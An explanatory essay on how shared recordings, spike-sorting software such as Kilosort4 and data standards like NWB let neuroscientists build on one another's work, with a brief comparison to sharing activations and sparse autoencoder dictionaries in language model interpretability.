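# Shared Data, Software and Standards in Neuroscience, and Their Counterparts in Language Model Interpretability

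## Background on neural recordings, language model activations and what is shared

Systems neuroscience studies how groups of neurons, the brain's signalling cells, process information and produce behaviour. Its instruments now record hundreds or thousands of neurons at once. Few laboratories can do every part of this work themselves, from the surgery to the statistics, so many rely on recordings, programs and file formats that other groups have made public. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI models. Its researchers work on language models, which generate text by predicting it piece by piece, and they have also begun to share intermediate products.

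Shared recordings let researchers study the brain without running an experiment themselves. Delaney and O'Donnell (2023), who both worked in university schools of computing and engineering, did this in *Fast-local and slow-global neural ensembles in the mouse brain*. They asked whether neurons that are active together tend to sit in one brain region or spread over several. They used a public dataset from three awake mice. Another group had recorded from nine brain regions in each mouse, with eight probes, for about an hour. That group had already used a program called Kilosort2 to turn the voltages into a list of times at which each cell fired, and Delaney and O'Donnell analysed this list.

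They picked about 500 neurons per mouse, counted each neuron's firings in time bins between 10 milliseconds and 3 seconds wide, and calculated how closely the counts of every pair rose and fell together. In 100-millisecond bins, pairs within a region had stronger correlations than pairs in different regions. In one-second bins, the difference nearly vanished. For one example pair from different regions, the correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.4. They call this an average tendency and concede that changes in the animals' behaviour may account for much of the slow, brain-wide correlation. The finding was still new, and it came from data that other researchers had recorded.

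### How a spike reaches an electrode

Neurons signal with spikes, also called action potentials. At rest, the inside of a neuron is at about −60 millivolts relative to the outside. During a spike, this voltage rises and falls back over one to several milliseconds, as *Circuit Models and Experimental Noise Measurements of Micropipette Amplifiers* describes. Experimenters can measure this change directly by piercing the cell or attaching a pipette to it. This gives a large, clean signal, but only from a cell or two at a time.

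Extracellular recording gives up a clean signal in order to record more neurons. When a neuron spikes, currents cross its membrane and spread through the fluid between cells. The fluid conducts well, so an electrode beside the cell picks up only small voltage differences, typically far below a millivolt, or about a hundredth of the difference across the membrane, according to *LFPy*, which presents a tool for simulating such signals. The signal also weakens quickly with distance. In the models of *Contribution of the Axon Initial Segment to Action Potentials Recorded Extracellularly*, the cell body and the first stretch of its axon act like two opposite poles at the start of a spike, and their joint effect falls with the square of the distance. The shape of the recorded spike also depends on where the electrode sits relative to the cell.

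Brain tissue is so dense that several neurons usually lie within range of any one electrode. Buccino, Sridhar and colleagues put that range at tens of micrometres in *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data*. The voltage at a single electrode is therefore the sum of several cells' spikes plus noise. The spikes can be separated because each cell's spikes also appear on several neighbouring electrodes, with a different size and shape on each, and this pattern is fairly distinctive. Spike sorting finds the spikes and uses these patterns to assign each one to a putative neuron, called a unit.

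Units are only putative neurons, because a unit may contain spikes from more than one cell. The number that count as single neurons depends on how strict the quality checks are. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, a survey by 12 laboratories, reports 621,733 units from 699 probe insertions. Of these, 75,708, or about one in eight, passed stringent checks as well-isolated neurons.

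Most of the electrode recordings in the following sections come from Neuropixels, a family of needle-like silicon probes. According to the methods of *A stable, distributed code for cue value in mouse cortex*, the 1.0 model has 960 recording sites and the four-pronged 2.0 model has 5,120, of which an experimenter can record from 384 at once. A newer version can record from 1,536 sites at once. Researchers have used the probes in fish, reptiles, rodents, monkeys and humans, according to *Ultra high density Neuropixels probes improve detection and identification in neuronal recordings* (2025).

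Calcium imaging is the main alternative to electrodes. Calcium enters a neuron when it spikes, and experimenters can make neurons produce a protein that glows more brightly as calcium rises. A microscope then films the tissue, and each cell shows up as a spot in the picture. Experimenters can also breed mice in which only certain types of cell make the protein, so they know which type they are watching, which electrodes mostly don't reveal.

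Imaging is slower than electrode recording. Fluorescence changes more slowly than voltage, and Pachitariu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *A critical initialization for biological neural networks*, note that one common sensor, GCaMP6s, dampens fast activity. They switched to a faster sensor and filmed at 22 frames a second, whereas electrode recordings take about 30,000 samples a second. Delaney and O'Donnell doubted that imaging across several regions could have revealed their effect, since it is slower and noisier. The recording method therefore limits which questions other researchers can later answer with a shared dataset, however well its makers document it.

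### Data, software and standards

Groups share three rather different kinds of thing, and each saves the next researcher a different kind of work.

Reusing shared data spares researchers the equipment, surgical skill, months of recording and animals that a new experiment would require. *Neuroscience's open-data revolution is just getting started*, an essay by Benjamin Dichter in The Transmitter, gives the example of Jordan Farrell, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford when the COVID-19 shutdown began. Farrell's project needed simultaneous recordings from many brain regions, so Farrell turned to public recordings from the Allen Institute and University College London. Dichter runs a company with a financial stake in the archive and file format that the essay promotes, so its enthusiasm needs some discounting.

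The resulting paper, *Neural and behavioural state switching during hippocampal dentate spikes* (Farrell, Hwaun and colleagues, 2024), is about brief bursts of synchronised activity in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. The finding that firing rises across much of the brain during one type of these bursts is based on 23 public recording sessions from 20 mice. The finding that silencing neural activity during the bursts impairs memory required new experiments, because nobody can intervene in activity that has already been recorded.

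Free analysis software spares laboratories from inventing and tuning their own methods. Many laboratories that need spikes, for example, have nobody who could write a competitive spike sorter. They still need the computing power to run the software. Buccino and colleagues estimate that a two-hour recording with six 384-channel probes takes more than two days to process on a single machine.

A standard is an agreement on how to describe and store data. It saves people from having to work out the conventions of whoever made a file, and it lets one program open files from many laboratories. CRCNS, a public collection of neuroscience datasets launched in 2008, imposes no format, and de Vries, Siegle and Koch point out in *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* that each of its datasets follows its own packaging conventions. A researcher who wants one recording can email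 the laboratory if something is unclear, but this is impractical for someone who wants to compare fifty. The best-known remedy is Neurodata Without Borders (NWB), a common format for neurophysiology. As with most standards, the people who share data have to do the work of converting it, though most of the benefit goes to others.

### Raw data, derived data and metadata

Raw data are what the instrument produced, such as the voltages from every electrode or every frame of a video. Derived data are what someone calculated from them, such as spike times or the brightness of each cell over time. Raw data are much larger. One Neuropixels session from the Allen Brain Observatory, a survey of activity in the mouse visual system, generates about 1.2 terabytes of raw data, though most users want only the spike times.

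De Vries and colleagues, who helped build that survey, describe the choice of what to release as a dilemma. If they had published only a compact table of the stimuli each cell prefers, later users could have asked only about those preferences. If they had published only raw voltages, few people would have had the means or patience to process them. They released spike times and fluorescence traces for general use, along with several intermediate products, and released the raw files separately for people who develop processing methods.

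The ready-made spike times are convenient, but they depend on decisions made by the group that first processed the recordings. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* uses units that Kilosort2 had already extracted from 58 Allen sessions, filtered by the default quality criteria. If the sorter systematically merged or split certain cells, researchers using these units would inherit the errors and be unlikely to notice them.

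Researchers who have the raw recordings can sort the spikes again with newer software. Pachitariu and colleagues did this with earlier eight-probe recordings from three mice, apparently the ones that Delaney and O'Donnell had used. They used Kilosort4, a later version of the sorting program, and obtained 7,555 units that passed its default check, whereas the earlier sorting had given 6,426 stable units. The two counts use different criteria, so the increase doesn't measure accuracy. They could not have re-sorted the data from the old spike times alone. *An AI Agent for cell-type specific brain computer interfaces* also starts from raw Neuropixels recordings that others had released, so it required no new animals.

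Neither kind of data is much use without metadata, which describes what the numbers refer to. Delaney and O'Donnell could not have posed their question without knowing which brain region each unit came from. Other details are easier to overlook, such as how the apparatus was set up. Farrell and colleagues combined two public datasets but took pupil size and running speed only from the Allen sessions. In the other dataset, the wheel stood at right angles to the mouse, so it could not run forwards, and changes in screen brightness could have altered its pupils. Without a description of the apparatus, a user would probably have averaged the measurements from the two datasets.

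The same danger exists within one institution. De Vries and colleagues report that a naive comparison of the Allen Institute's imaging and electrode surveys of the same visual areas shows substantial discrepancies, which disappear only when the comparison accounts for each method's biases and the processing steps behind each measure.

### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it computes a list of numbers, which its layers revise in turn using the lists for earlier tokens. These numbers are the model's activations. A medium-sized model has dozens of layers and a few thousand numbers in each list.

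Recording a language model's activations is easier than recording neural activity. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can run a text through it and read every activation, with practically no noise, as often as they like. A neuroscientist can't repeat a mouse's recording session exactly. An archive of raw activations is therefore less valuable than an archive of raw voltages when the weights are public, because anyone can regenerate the activations from the weights and the text. Outsiders usually have no access to the activations of a model whose developer keeps the weights private.

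Activations are hard to interpret because a single entry in the list often responds to several unrelated things, and a single meaningful property may be spread across many entries. An electrode that picks up several cells poses a similar problem, but its voltage trace comes from a definite set of neurons, and with enough effort an experimenter can record one of them from the inside and check the spike sorter's output. Nobody has a corresponding set of true components for a language model's activations, or a guarantee that one exists.

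A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to break activations into simpler parts. It converts each list of activations into strengths for a much larger set of features, then approximates the original list by adding up a fixed direction for each feature, multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts the network to make this approximation close while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. Researchers hope that each feature will then correspond to something a person can recognise, such as French text or the names of chemicals, and they look for this by reading the passages on which the feature is strongest. The complete set of learned features is called a dictionary. Training a good one means running the language model over a very large body of text, usually once for every layer of interest, and making many technical choices. Researchers release trained dictionaries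 so that others can skip this work and so that different groups can study the same features, since separate training runs may not produce the same ones.

A released dictionary fits more than one of the categories from neuroscience. It is a file of numbers derived from a model's activations, but people use it like a program, passing new activations in and getting feature strengths out. It also needs metadata as much as any recording does, because users have to know the exact model, the layer, the point within the layer and any rescaling of the inputs. Applying a dictionary to the wrong layer may well produce meaningless output in the right format.

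### When work accumulates

A field can share a great deal without building much on it. The sections below hold each resource to a working criterion, which is a choice made for the purpose and comes from none of the works cited. *Work accumulates when a later result takes an earlier output as its input, and would otherwise have cost much more or been impossible.*

Neither citing a dataset's original paper nor downloading the data meets the criterion. Researchers cite the paper for many reasons, and de Vries and colleagues found it hard to tell from citations who had reused the data. Many downloads lead to no further work.

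Delaney and O'Donnell's study passes easily. It used a published list of spike times. To record the data themselves, they would have had to find a laboratory and put eight probes into each of several mice. The study by Pachitariu and colleagues passes for its electrode analyses, though the team also made new imaging recordings in 26 mice. This second study is weaker evidence that strangers can use what others share, because Pachitariu and Stringer are among Kilosort's developers and Stringer was first author of the study that first described the eight-probe recordings.

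The clause about cost will often require judgement. A researcher who uses a released dictionary for a small model might have been able to train a passable substitute in a few days, so it is debatable how much the release contributed. An earlier output can also meet the criterion and still be wrong. If a study depends entirely on someone else's units or features, mistakes in them can affect its results.

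## Collecting recordings that strangers can use

A laboratory usually records neurons to answer its own question, and it chooses the animals, brain area and stimuli to suit that question. In much of the classic work on vision, experimenters also adjusted the stimulus by hand until the neuron they were recording responded. Such data are hard for others to reuse because the conditions differ from one neuron to the next.

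Around 2012 the Allen Institute in Seattle began planning recordings mainly for other researchers to use. It built the Allen Brain Observatory, a set of standard instruments and procedures for recording from awake mice. The observatory's first two surveys, both named Visual Coding, used calcium imaging and Neuropixels probes respectively. Christof Koch, the institute's president when the first data came out, called the observatory an "industrial approach" and compared it to astronomy, as Lewis reported in *Allen Institute Launches Brain Observatory*. Koch expected theorists around the world to analyse observations made by others.

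### Surveys without a hypothesis

The team had no hypothesis to guide its choice of stimuli, so it chose them for variety. The mice saw striped patterns called gratings, both drifting and still, and small patches at different points on the screen, which reveal the part of the visual field that each neuron responds to. They also saw photographs, film clips (including the opening shot of Orson Welles's *Touch of Evil*) and a blank grey screen, which shows what the neurons do when there is no image to see. The mice had no task. Their heads were held still, but they sat on a disc that turned under their feet, so they could run whenever they liked. The electrode experiments fitted all the stimuli into one session of about three hours, while the imaging experiments spread them over three one-hour sessions with the same neurons.

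The Neuropixels survey standardized its procedures as well as its stimuli. *Survey of spiking in the mouse visual system reveals functional hierarchy* (Siegle, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes how trained staff followed written instructions to take every mouse through the same steps. They first mapped the visual areas on the surface of each mouse's cortex, since their positions vary between animals. They then aimed up to six probes at six of these areas and pushed them up to 3.5 millimetres into the brain to reach the visual parts of the thalamus, a relay station deep below the cortex. The probes passed through the hippocampus on the way. The team had no plans for the hippocampal data but kept and released them, and several outside groups later built studies on them.

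Quality control cut the Neuropixels survey from 87 experiments to 58. The exclusion rules did not depend on who ran the experiment or how the neurons responded. This matters more for a survey than for an ordinary study. If staff had dropped sessions in which the neurons behaved oddly, the data would have made the visual system look more regular than it is, and every later user would have had no way to tell.

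De Vries and colleagues count over 63,000 neurons in the imaging survey, from six areas and four layers of the cortex. The neurons come from 14 transgenic mouse lines, which differ in the cell types that carry the fluorescent sensor. The Neuropixels survey has over 40,000 units that passed quality control, from four mouse lines and more than 14 brain regions.

The institute released the first imaging data in July 2016 and added to them three times. It released the Neuropixels data in October 2019. The data came out before the institute's own papers, by more than three years for the imaging survey and 15 months for the Neuropixels survey. Outsiders could therefore publish first, and one group posted a preprint using the Neuropixels data within a month of their release. Most university laboratories would find it hard to release data this early, because a doctoral student's career may depend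 on the first paper from a dataset. It is probably easier for an institute that exists partly to produce resources.

### What the institute released

Some kinds of biological data are easy to condense. A survey of gene expression, for example, can become a table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene, and most users will need nothing else. Recordings of neural activity are harder to condense because researchers use them in such different ways. Some analyse each cell in a session separately, while others study how hundreds of neurons vary together from moment to moment. A table of each cell's preferred stimulus would be enough for only a few researchers in the first group, and it would be no use to the second.

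For each session, the institute instead put the data most people need into one NWB file: the spike times or fluorescence traces, the time each stimulus appeared, and the mouse's running speed and pupil measurements. Running and pupil size matter even to someone interested only in vision, because neurons in visual cortex respond differently when the animal is running or alert.

The same file holds intermediate products. For imaging, these include each cell's outline, the brightness of the tissue around it, and the traces before and after software separated overlapping cells. For electrodes, they include each unit's waveform on neighbouring channels. A user who suspects that light from one cell has leaked into another's trace can check without going back to the film. The raw films and voltages are stored separately in the public cloud. De Vries and colleagues call it fortuitous that they had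 provided the raw files too, since many users turned out to want them.

Users reach the data through the AllenSDK, a free Python package that lets them search for sessions by metadata, such as brain area or mouse line, and load the parts they want. The imaging survey also had a website with summary plots for every cell and experiment, which anyone could browse without installing anything. The institute did not build one for the Neuropixels survey because such a site is expensive to develop and most users preferred to work on the data in their own software. A website also limits visitors to the analyses its designers thought of, which defeats much of the purpose of a survey without a hypothesis.

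### What eight users ran into

De Vries and colleagues interviewed eight scientists who had published papers based on the data. Some wanted a feature that no other dataset had, such as the number of regions recorded at once. Others could not collect that kind of data themselves, such as an imaging laboratory that wanted electrode recordings. Others wanted to check their own findings against independent data.

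Most users began with the AllenSDK, but several found it easier to export a list of links and download the files directly, especially if they worked in Matlab rather than Python. Downloads were slow, and the details of the preprocessing were hard to follow. Some users had to learn to run jobs on their university's computing cluster or find new ways to organise so much data. When the institute updated the original Neuropixels files to match the latest version of the NWB standard, older versions of the AllenSDK could no longer read them. One user faced a journal referee who doubted that anyone could properly validate data they hadn't collected.

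In most cases an email to the institute cleared up the problem. Those eight therefore depended on people who remembered how the resource had been made and had time to reply. A university laboratory often loses that knowledge when a student graduates.

All eight interviewees had succeeded and published, so the sample also leaves out people who downloaded the files, got stuck and gave up. Those people would know much more about the obstacles.

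### Why two surveys of the same areas disagreed

The two Visual Coding surveys gave different results, even though they used the same main types of stimulus and the institute had matched their rigs as closely as it could. Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021), many of whom had worked on the surveys, investigated why in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging*.

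They restricted the comparison to cells that were probably excitatory, meaning cells that tend to make other neurons fire, in five cortical areas. This left 41,578 imaged neurons from 170 mice and 11,030 units from 52 mice. For each they calculated three things:

- *Responsiveness*: whether the neuron reacts to a type of stimulus at all. They counted it as responsive if its activity rose significantly on at least a quarter of the presentations of its best stimulus.
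- *Preference*: which version of the stimulus produces the largest response, such as a particular direction of drift.
- *Selectivity*: how strongly the neuron favours some versions over others.

Preferences agreed well between the two surveys. But the electrode data had a larger share of responsive neurons for every area and every type of stimulus, and the responsive neurons were more selective in the imaging data. Someone who had downloaded only one survey would have had no reason to suspect either bias.

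Several ordinary explanations for the gap failed. The electrode recordings contained more cells from one deep layer of the cortex, and the mice in those experiments ran more, but matching the two datasets for layer or for running changed almost nothing. The team also tested whether the sensor protein had altered the neurons by making electrode recordings in mice that carried it, and found no change that could account for the gap.

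Most of the difference in selectivity came from how calcium signals represent spikes. The sensor responds disproportionately to bursts, so four spikes in quick succession can produce a signal many times larger than four isolated ones. Single spikes often go undetected. In cells that other researchers had recorded with both methods at once, about three-quarters of the 100-millisecond windows that contained spikes had no detectable calcium event.

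A small calculation shows how this inflates selectivity. The main measure that Siegle and colleagues used, lifetime sparseness, is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to all versions of a stimulus and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. With *n* versions and an average response *r* to each, the usual formula is

S = (1 − (mean of *r*)² / (mean of *r*²)) / (1 − 1/*n*).

A hypothetical neuron fires a burst of four spikes to one of eight directions and a single spike to each of the other seven. Its spike counts give an S of about 0.39. If imaging detects the burst but misses the seven single spikes, the same activity gives an S of 1.

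To test this explanation, the team used a model of the sensor to turn each unit's spikes in the electrode data into a simulated fluorescence trace, then analysed these traces with the same software as the real ones. (Inferring spikes from fluorescence is much less certain, because many different spike trains could produce the same slow trace.) The team measured the mismatch between the two surveys on a scale from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that do not overlap. For selectivity to drifting gratings, the mismatch fell from 0.41 to 0.14. Random subsets of the imaging data differed from one another by about 0.06, so the model removed most of the discrepancy but not all of it.

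The model barely changed the overall fraction of responsive units, because the 8% or so that switched between responsive and unresponsive did so in roughly equal numbers each way. Siegle and colleagues concluded that the difference in responsiveness between imaging and electrode recordings came mostly from which neurons the electrodes pick up. A microscope shows every cell that carries the sensor, including silent ones, whereas an electrode can only detect a neuron that spikes. The number of units per probe implied a density of about 42,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, less than half the known density of excitatory cells in that part of the brain. The neurons the probes missed are presumably quiet, and quiet neurons tend to be unresponsive.

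Spike sorting adds to the bias. If the software assigns a few spikes from a responsive neuron to an unresponsive neighbour, the neighbour will seem responsive too. Some of these errors can be detected from spike timing, because a neuron cannot fire again for about a millisecond after a spike. A unit with spikes closer together than that must include more than one cell. When the team kept only units with no such violations, the two surveys matched better on both responsiveness and selectivity. Discarding the quietest imaged neurons also improved the match in responsiveness, but it required removing 61% to 93% of them, depending on the area, and made the match in selectivity worse.

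The choice of software also affected the imaging results. The team compared two methods for extracting discrete events from a fluorescence trace. Both tracked the true firing rate about equally well in the cells recorded both ways, but one reported false events in about 21% of 100-millisecond windows and the other in 8%. For one example neuron, switching from the stricter method to the looser one cut a measure of orientation selectivity from 0.91 to 0.45. The team advises against adjusting such a method until the surveys agree, because no single setting fixed both measures and because doing so would treat the electrode data as the truth, which they aren't.

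These biases affected one of the institute's main conclusions. Its original analysis of the imaging data grouped neurons by which of four types of stimulus they responded to reliably. Only about 10% responded to all four, and the largest group responded to none, which suggested that standard models of vision leave out much of what visual cortex does. In the electrode data, the same analysis found that about 40% of units responded to all four types and every unit responded to at least one. When the team raised the threshold for a reliable response in the electrode data from 25% to 40% of presentations, the groups in the two datasets became very similar. The team had chosen 40% because it gave the best match, so some similarity was guaranteed. Still, it would be surprising for a change in one threshold to align all the groups if the surveys had truly sampled different kinds of response. The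 actual share of neurons that respond to none of the stimuli remains uncertain.

The same problem appears with equipment other than the Allen Institute's. *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared spikes and fluorescence in matched groups of neurons in behaving mice, and also found discrepancies in selectivity and in how well the activity of a whole population reveals what the animal is doing or seeing.

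### One protocol in many laboratories

The Allen Institute controlled its experimental conditions by doing everything in one organisation. Most neuroscientists work in small university laboratories, and we can infer little about their consistency from the institute's. The International Brain Laboratory (IBL), a consortium of such laboratories in Europe and the United States, agreed to run the same experiment in all of them. Under its founding plan, *An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience*, two laboratories would record at each location in the brain so that members could compare the results before pooling them.

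Tests of mouse behaviour are known to give different results in different places, even with similar apparatus. *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice* cites evidence that the sex of the experimenter can sway tests of pain and stress, and that inbred mice, though nearly identical genetically, vary as much in their behaviour as outbred ones. The consortium therefore standardized the task first. A striped patch appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a small wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the centre. A correct turn earns water, and a wrong one brings a burst of noise and a two-second wait. The patch appears more often on one side for some dozens of trials and then, without warning, more often on the other, so a mouse does better if it keeps track of which side has been more likely lately. When seven laboratories trained 140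 mice with the same protocol, the animals' learning and performance were highly reproducible.

*Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice* (Banga, Benson and colleagues, 2025) reports the harder test of whether neural recordings from different laboratories would agree. Ten laboratories made 121 recordings, aiming Neuropixels probes at the same spot while mice performed this task. The planned path ran through a visual area of the cortex, two parts of the hippocampus and two parts of the thalamus.

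Of these, the team kept 82. Equipment failures ended ten, and in eight cases the team could not reconstruct where the probe had gone. Ten more had too many noisy channels. Another six failed for drift, electrical artefacts, seizure-like activity, general noise or a low yield of neurons, and in five the mouse had completed fewer than 400 trials. About a third of the recordings were therefore lost, as in the Allen Neuropixels survey's quality control. Anyone who budgets for a shared dataset should probably expect to pay for one and a half times as many recordings as they will release.

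Hitting the target was difficult. On average, a probe entered the brain 356 micrometres from the planned point. Experimenters had deliberately shifted some probes to avoid blood vessels, but those shifts averaged only 104 micrometres. Most of the remaining error probably came from a mismatch between the brain and the skull landmarks that surgeons use to position probes. Several probes missed the thalamic targets altogether. No laboratory was detectably worse than the others, so better training in one place would not have solved the problem. The team had to use images of each brain afterwards to find out which regions it had recorded.

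Once neurons were assigned to the correct regions, the basic properties of the recordings agreed well across laboratories. The team compared neuron yield, firing rates, spike size, background noise and the power of slow voltage fluctuations in each of the five regions. Only spike size in the visual area differed significantly.

The laboratories agreed less about what the neurons did during the task, which is the subject of most studies. The share of neurons that reacted to the stimulus in the visual area differed between laboratories because all four mice in one laboratory had an unusually high share. The size of the reactions varied more, particularly in the thalamus. In one thalamic region, neurons in one laboratory showed no average change in firing around the start of a movement, while those in another showed a large and consistent change. If either laboratory had published alone, readers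 would have been confident in a conclusion that the other's data contradicted. Banga and colleagues looked for an explanation in the mice's behaviour, the way they turned the wheel and the exact positions of the neurons, but found none.

An analysis that used more information about each neuron did better. The team summarised every neuron by 32 numbers that describe how its activity depends on the stimulus, the choice, the reward and the animal's movements. A classifier given these numbers could identify a neuron's brain region better than chance, but not the laboratory that had recorded it. This is only partly reassuring, because the classifier was not very good at identifying regions (it scored 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and so could easily have missed modest differences between laboratories.

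The study's definition of reproducibility is another reason for caution. It counts a result as reproducible when laboratories do not differ systematically, so a measurement that varies wildly within every laboratory can still count as reproducible. The ten laboratories also shared one pipeline for spike sorting and for locating the probes, so the design could not reveal the differences that groups would introduce by processing their own data. Banga and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on the reproducibility to expect from the literature.

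The team published its general criteria for keeping a recording under the name RIGOR, with code to apply them to other people's data.

| Applies to | Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | Yield | At least 0.1 good neurons per channel in each region |
| Whole recording | Noise | Median below 40 microvolts in the frequency band that contains spikes |
| Whole recording | Slow voltage fluctuations | Median change in power along the probe below 0.05 decibels per micrometre |
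| Whole recording | Visual inspection | No sharp drift, seizure-like activity, groups of noisy channels or artefacts |
| Single unit | Contamination | At least 90% confidence that under 10% of spikes come from other cells |
| Single unit | Missing spikes | No sign that the sorter lost the smallest spikes |
| Single unit | Spike size | Median above 50 microvolts |

Many of the rejected recordings were clear outliers, so the criteria evidently removed bad data. A person looking for noisy channels excluded far more recordings than the automatic thresholds for noise and yield, which caught one each. However, the team did not compare its criteria with alternatives, so the study does not show which thresholds made the results more reproducible, or whether looser ones would have worked as well.

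With the protocol in place, the consortium recorded from across the whole brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (*Nature*, September 2025) covers 279 brain areas, using 699 probe insertions in 139 mice. The laboratories divided up a grid of insertion points over one side of the brain, and each mouse also received a probe at the common target so that the laboratories could keep checking reproducibility. Signals about the visual stimulus appeared briefly in the classical visual areas and then spread to parts of the midbrain and hindbrain. Signals about the coming movement appeared almost everywhere in the brain.

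A single laboratory could hardly have shown this, since earlier studies mostly recorded where researchers already expected to find something. The coverage is uneven, though. Large areas received more probes than small ones, and some of the 201 regions in the main analyses had as few as 20 well-isolated neurons. Unlike the Allen Institute with its Neuropixels survey, the consortium provides both downloadable files and a website for browsing the recordings.

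### The cost in staff and in unasked questions

The Neuropixels survey's main paper has about 90 authors. De Vries and colleagues write that the surveys required scientists from several disciplines, hardware and software engineers, research associates and project managers, and that most academic laboratories could not assemble such a team. A consortium divides the work among its members, but each must buy the same rig, learn the same surgery and follow the same protocol for years.

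Koch, Svoboda and colleagues (2022), in *Next-generation brain observatories*, think collecting recordings that others can use gets much harder as the methods grow more complex and expensive. They argue for central facilities, modelled on telescopes and particle accelerators, where professional staff can produce better data faster than students who leave after a few years. Several of them work at the Allen Institute and others belong to the IBL, so they know the costs first-hand, and they also have an interest in getting such facilities funded.

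Standardisation also limits what users can study. The Visual Coding mice had no task to learn or decisions to make, so the data can't show how learning or decisions change the responses of visual cortex. Users also can't find out how the neurons would have responded to a picture that was not in the stimulus set. A fixed set can still support new research. *Bracket Coding*, from July 2026, uses three of the original types of stimulus to study how visual activity divides into stable intervals. But when de Vries and colleagues asked users what they wanted from future releases, several requested different stimuli, preferably chosen with the wider community.

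The institute responded with OpenScope, a programme in which outsiders propose experiments and Allen Brain Observatory staff carry them out on the same kind of rigs. The US National Institutes of Health funds it through its BRAIN Initiative, and the programme selects projects by blinded review. It suits theorists best, who may have a precise prediction to test but no means of recording neurons. By 2022 several projects had produced preprints.

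Koch and colleagues write that such a programme loses the economies of scale that justify it if it accepts any species, behaviour and measurement, but that few people will want to use it if it standardises too much. OpenScope is also a partial return to the ordinary experiment, because each project starts from one team's question. A project's stimuli will usually be narrower than a survey's, so a later user with a different question may again find something missing, though they would at least know how the rig worked and be able to open the files.

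## Turning voltages into neurons with Kilosort

The Allen Institute and the IBL ran their Neuropixels recordings through a version of Kilosort before releasing them. Most people who use those datasets therefore start from Kilosort's output, even if they have never run the program. Kilosort began at University College London. *Fast and accurate spike sorting of high-channel count probes with KiloSort* (Pachitariu, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2016) describes the first version. The current version, Kilosort4, comes mainly from the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, and *Spike sorting with Kilosort4* (Pachitariu, Sridhar and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works.

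### Overlapping spikes, weak spikes and drift

A traditional sorter marks each time the voltage crosses a threshold, measures the shape of each pulse and groups similar shapes. This works well for an electrode beside one large, active neuron. On a dense probe, each spike appears on 5 to 50 channels, and other neurons fire on the same channels. When two nearby neurons fire within the same millisecond, their voltages add up to a shape that matches neither. A simple detector also has to ignore everything close to a peak it has already counted, to avoid counting the same spike several times. Kilosort4's first pass uses such a rule, and the first pass typically misses about half of all spikes.

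Spikes from neurons far from the probe are too small to sort, but there are so many that they add up to a continuous background. A weak spike from a closer neuron can be hard to distinguish from this background.

The third difficulty is drift. The brain floats inside the skull and shifts when the animal moves, and the tissue also settles slowly around the probe. According to *Drift correction*, a page in Kilosort's documentation, this movement is usually 5 to 20 micrometres over a recording of one to two hours, or more if the preparation is unstable. The rows of electrodes on a Neuropixels 1.0 probe are 20 micrometres apart, so a neuron can move from one row to the next. Its spikes then change size and shape, and a sorter may report one neuron as two.

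Fast drift can also produce false findings. If the probe shifts a little each time the mouse moves, a small neuron may slip out of range, and movement will appear to have silenced it. This result would not look suspicious, because most neurons do change their firing when an animal moves.

### Filtering and whitening

Kilosort4 processes a recording in batches of 60,000 samples, or two seconds. It first subtracts each channel's average. Then, at every instant, it subtracts the median across all channels, which removes interference that reaches the whole probe, such as electrical noise in the room. A filter then removes fluctuations slower than 300 cycles per second, since spikes are faster.

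The next step is whitening. Neighbouring channels pick up the same distant neurons, so their background noise rises and falls together. Without a correction, ten channels with the same noise would count as ten separate pieces of evidence. If *C* is the matrix of covariances between channels, Kilosort4 multiplies the data by

W = C^(−1/2),

with a small constant added for stability. This leaves the channels uncorrelated, with equal variance. Many transformations would do that, but this one changes the data least, so a spike stays centred on roughly the same electrodes. Kilosort4 calculates the weights for each channel from its 32 nearest neighbours, because a full matrix for 384 channels would have too many entries to estimate reliably.

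### Correcting for drift

Kilosort4 estimates the probe's movement from the spikes themselves. Garcia, Windolf and colleagues (2024), in *A Modular Implementation to Handle and Benchmark Drift Correction*, rebuilt the method in separate parts, which makes it easier to follow. The program first roughly detects spikes, then counts them by depth along the probe and by size for every two seconds of recording. The counts form a profile, with many large spikes at some depths and few at others, which shifts when the brain moves along the probe. The program shifts each profile in steps of 5 micrometres until it best matches the average profile, recalculates the average and repeats. It can then refine the estimate for separate stretches of the probe, since tissue at different depths does not always move together. Finally, it interpolates between electrodes to estimate the voltages that a stationary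 probe would have recorded.

Steinmetz, Aydin and colleagues (2021), in *Neuropixels 2.0*, tested this method in awake mice by moving the probe up and down in a known pattern, with an amplitude of 50 micrometres and a period of 100 seconds. In three recordings, the estimated position correlated with the true position at 0.74, 0.79 and 0.59. They also counted stable units, whose firing rate did not rise and fall with the probe's position. Correction raised the count from 156 to 181 in one recording, from 103 to 201 in another and from 22 to 108 in the third. The average correlation between firing rate and probe position fell from 0.22 to 0.07. Chance alone would give about 0.04, so a little of the effect remained.

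The method can't follow movements much faster than its two-second windows, and shorter windows would contain too few spikes. Garcia and colleagues note that matching everything to one average profile assumes that the neurons fire in much the same way throughout the session. *KIASORT* (2026), which presents a different sorter, adds that Kilosort4 treats drift as sliding along the probe. A sideways shift changes each neuron's waveform differently, and sliding the data up or down cannot undo that.

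### Generic and learned templates

Kilosort4 finds its first spikes by comparing the data with artificial templates. On a Neuropixels 1.0 probe, it tries six waveform shapes, each in five spatial sizes, at 1,536 positions (four per recorded channel), for a total of 46,080 templates. It detects a spike where one template fits better than any other nearby in space and time.

The program then describes each detected spike with six numbers for each of about ten nearby channels. The six numbers are the amounts of six standard curves, or principal components, that add up to approximate the waveform. The program groups spikes with similar descriptions, one 40-micrometre section of the probe at a time, and averages each group to produce a learned template. It then merges templates that are nearly the same.

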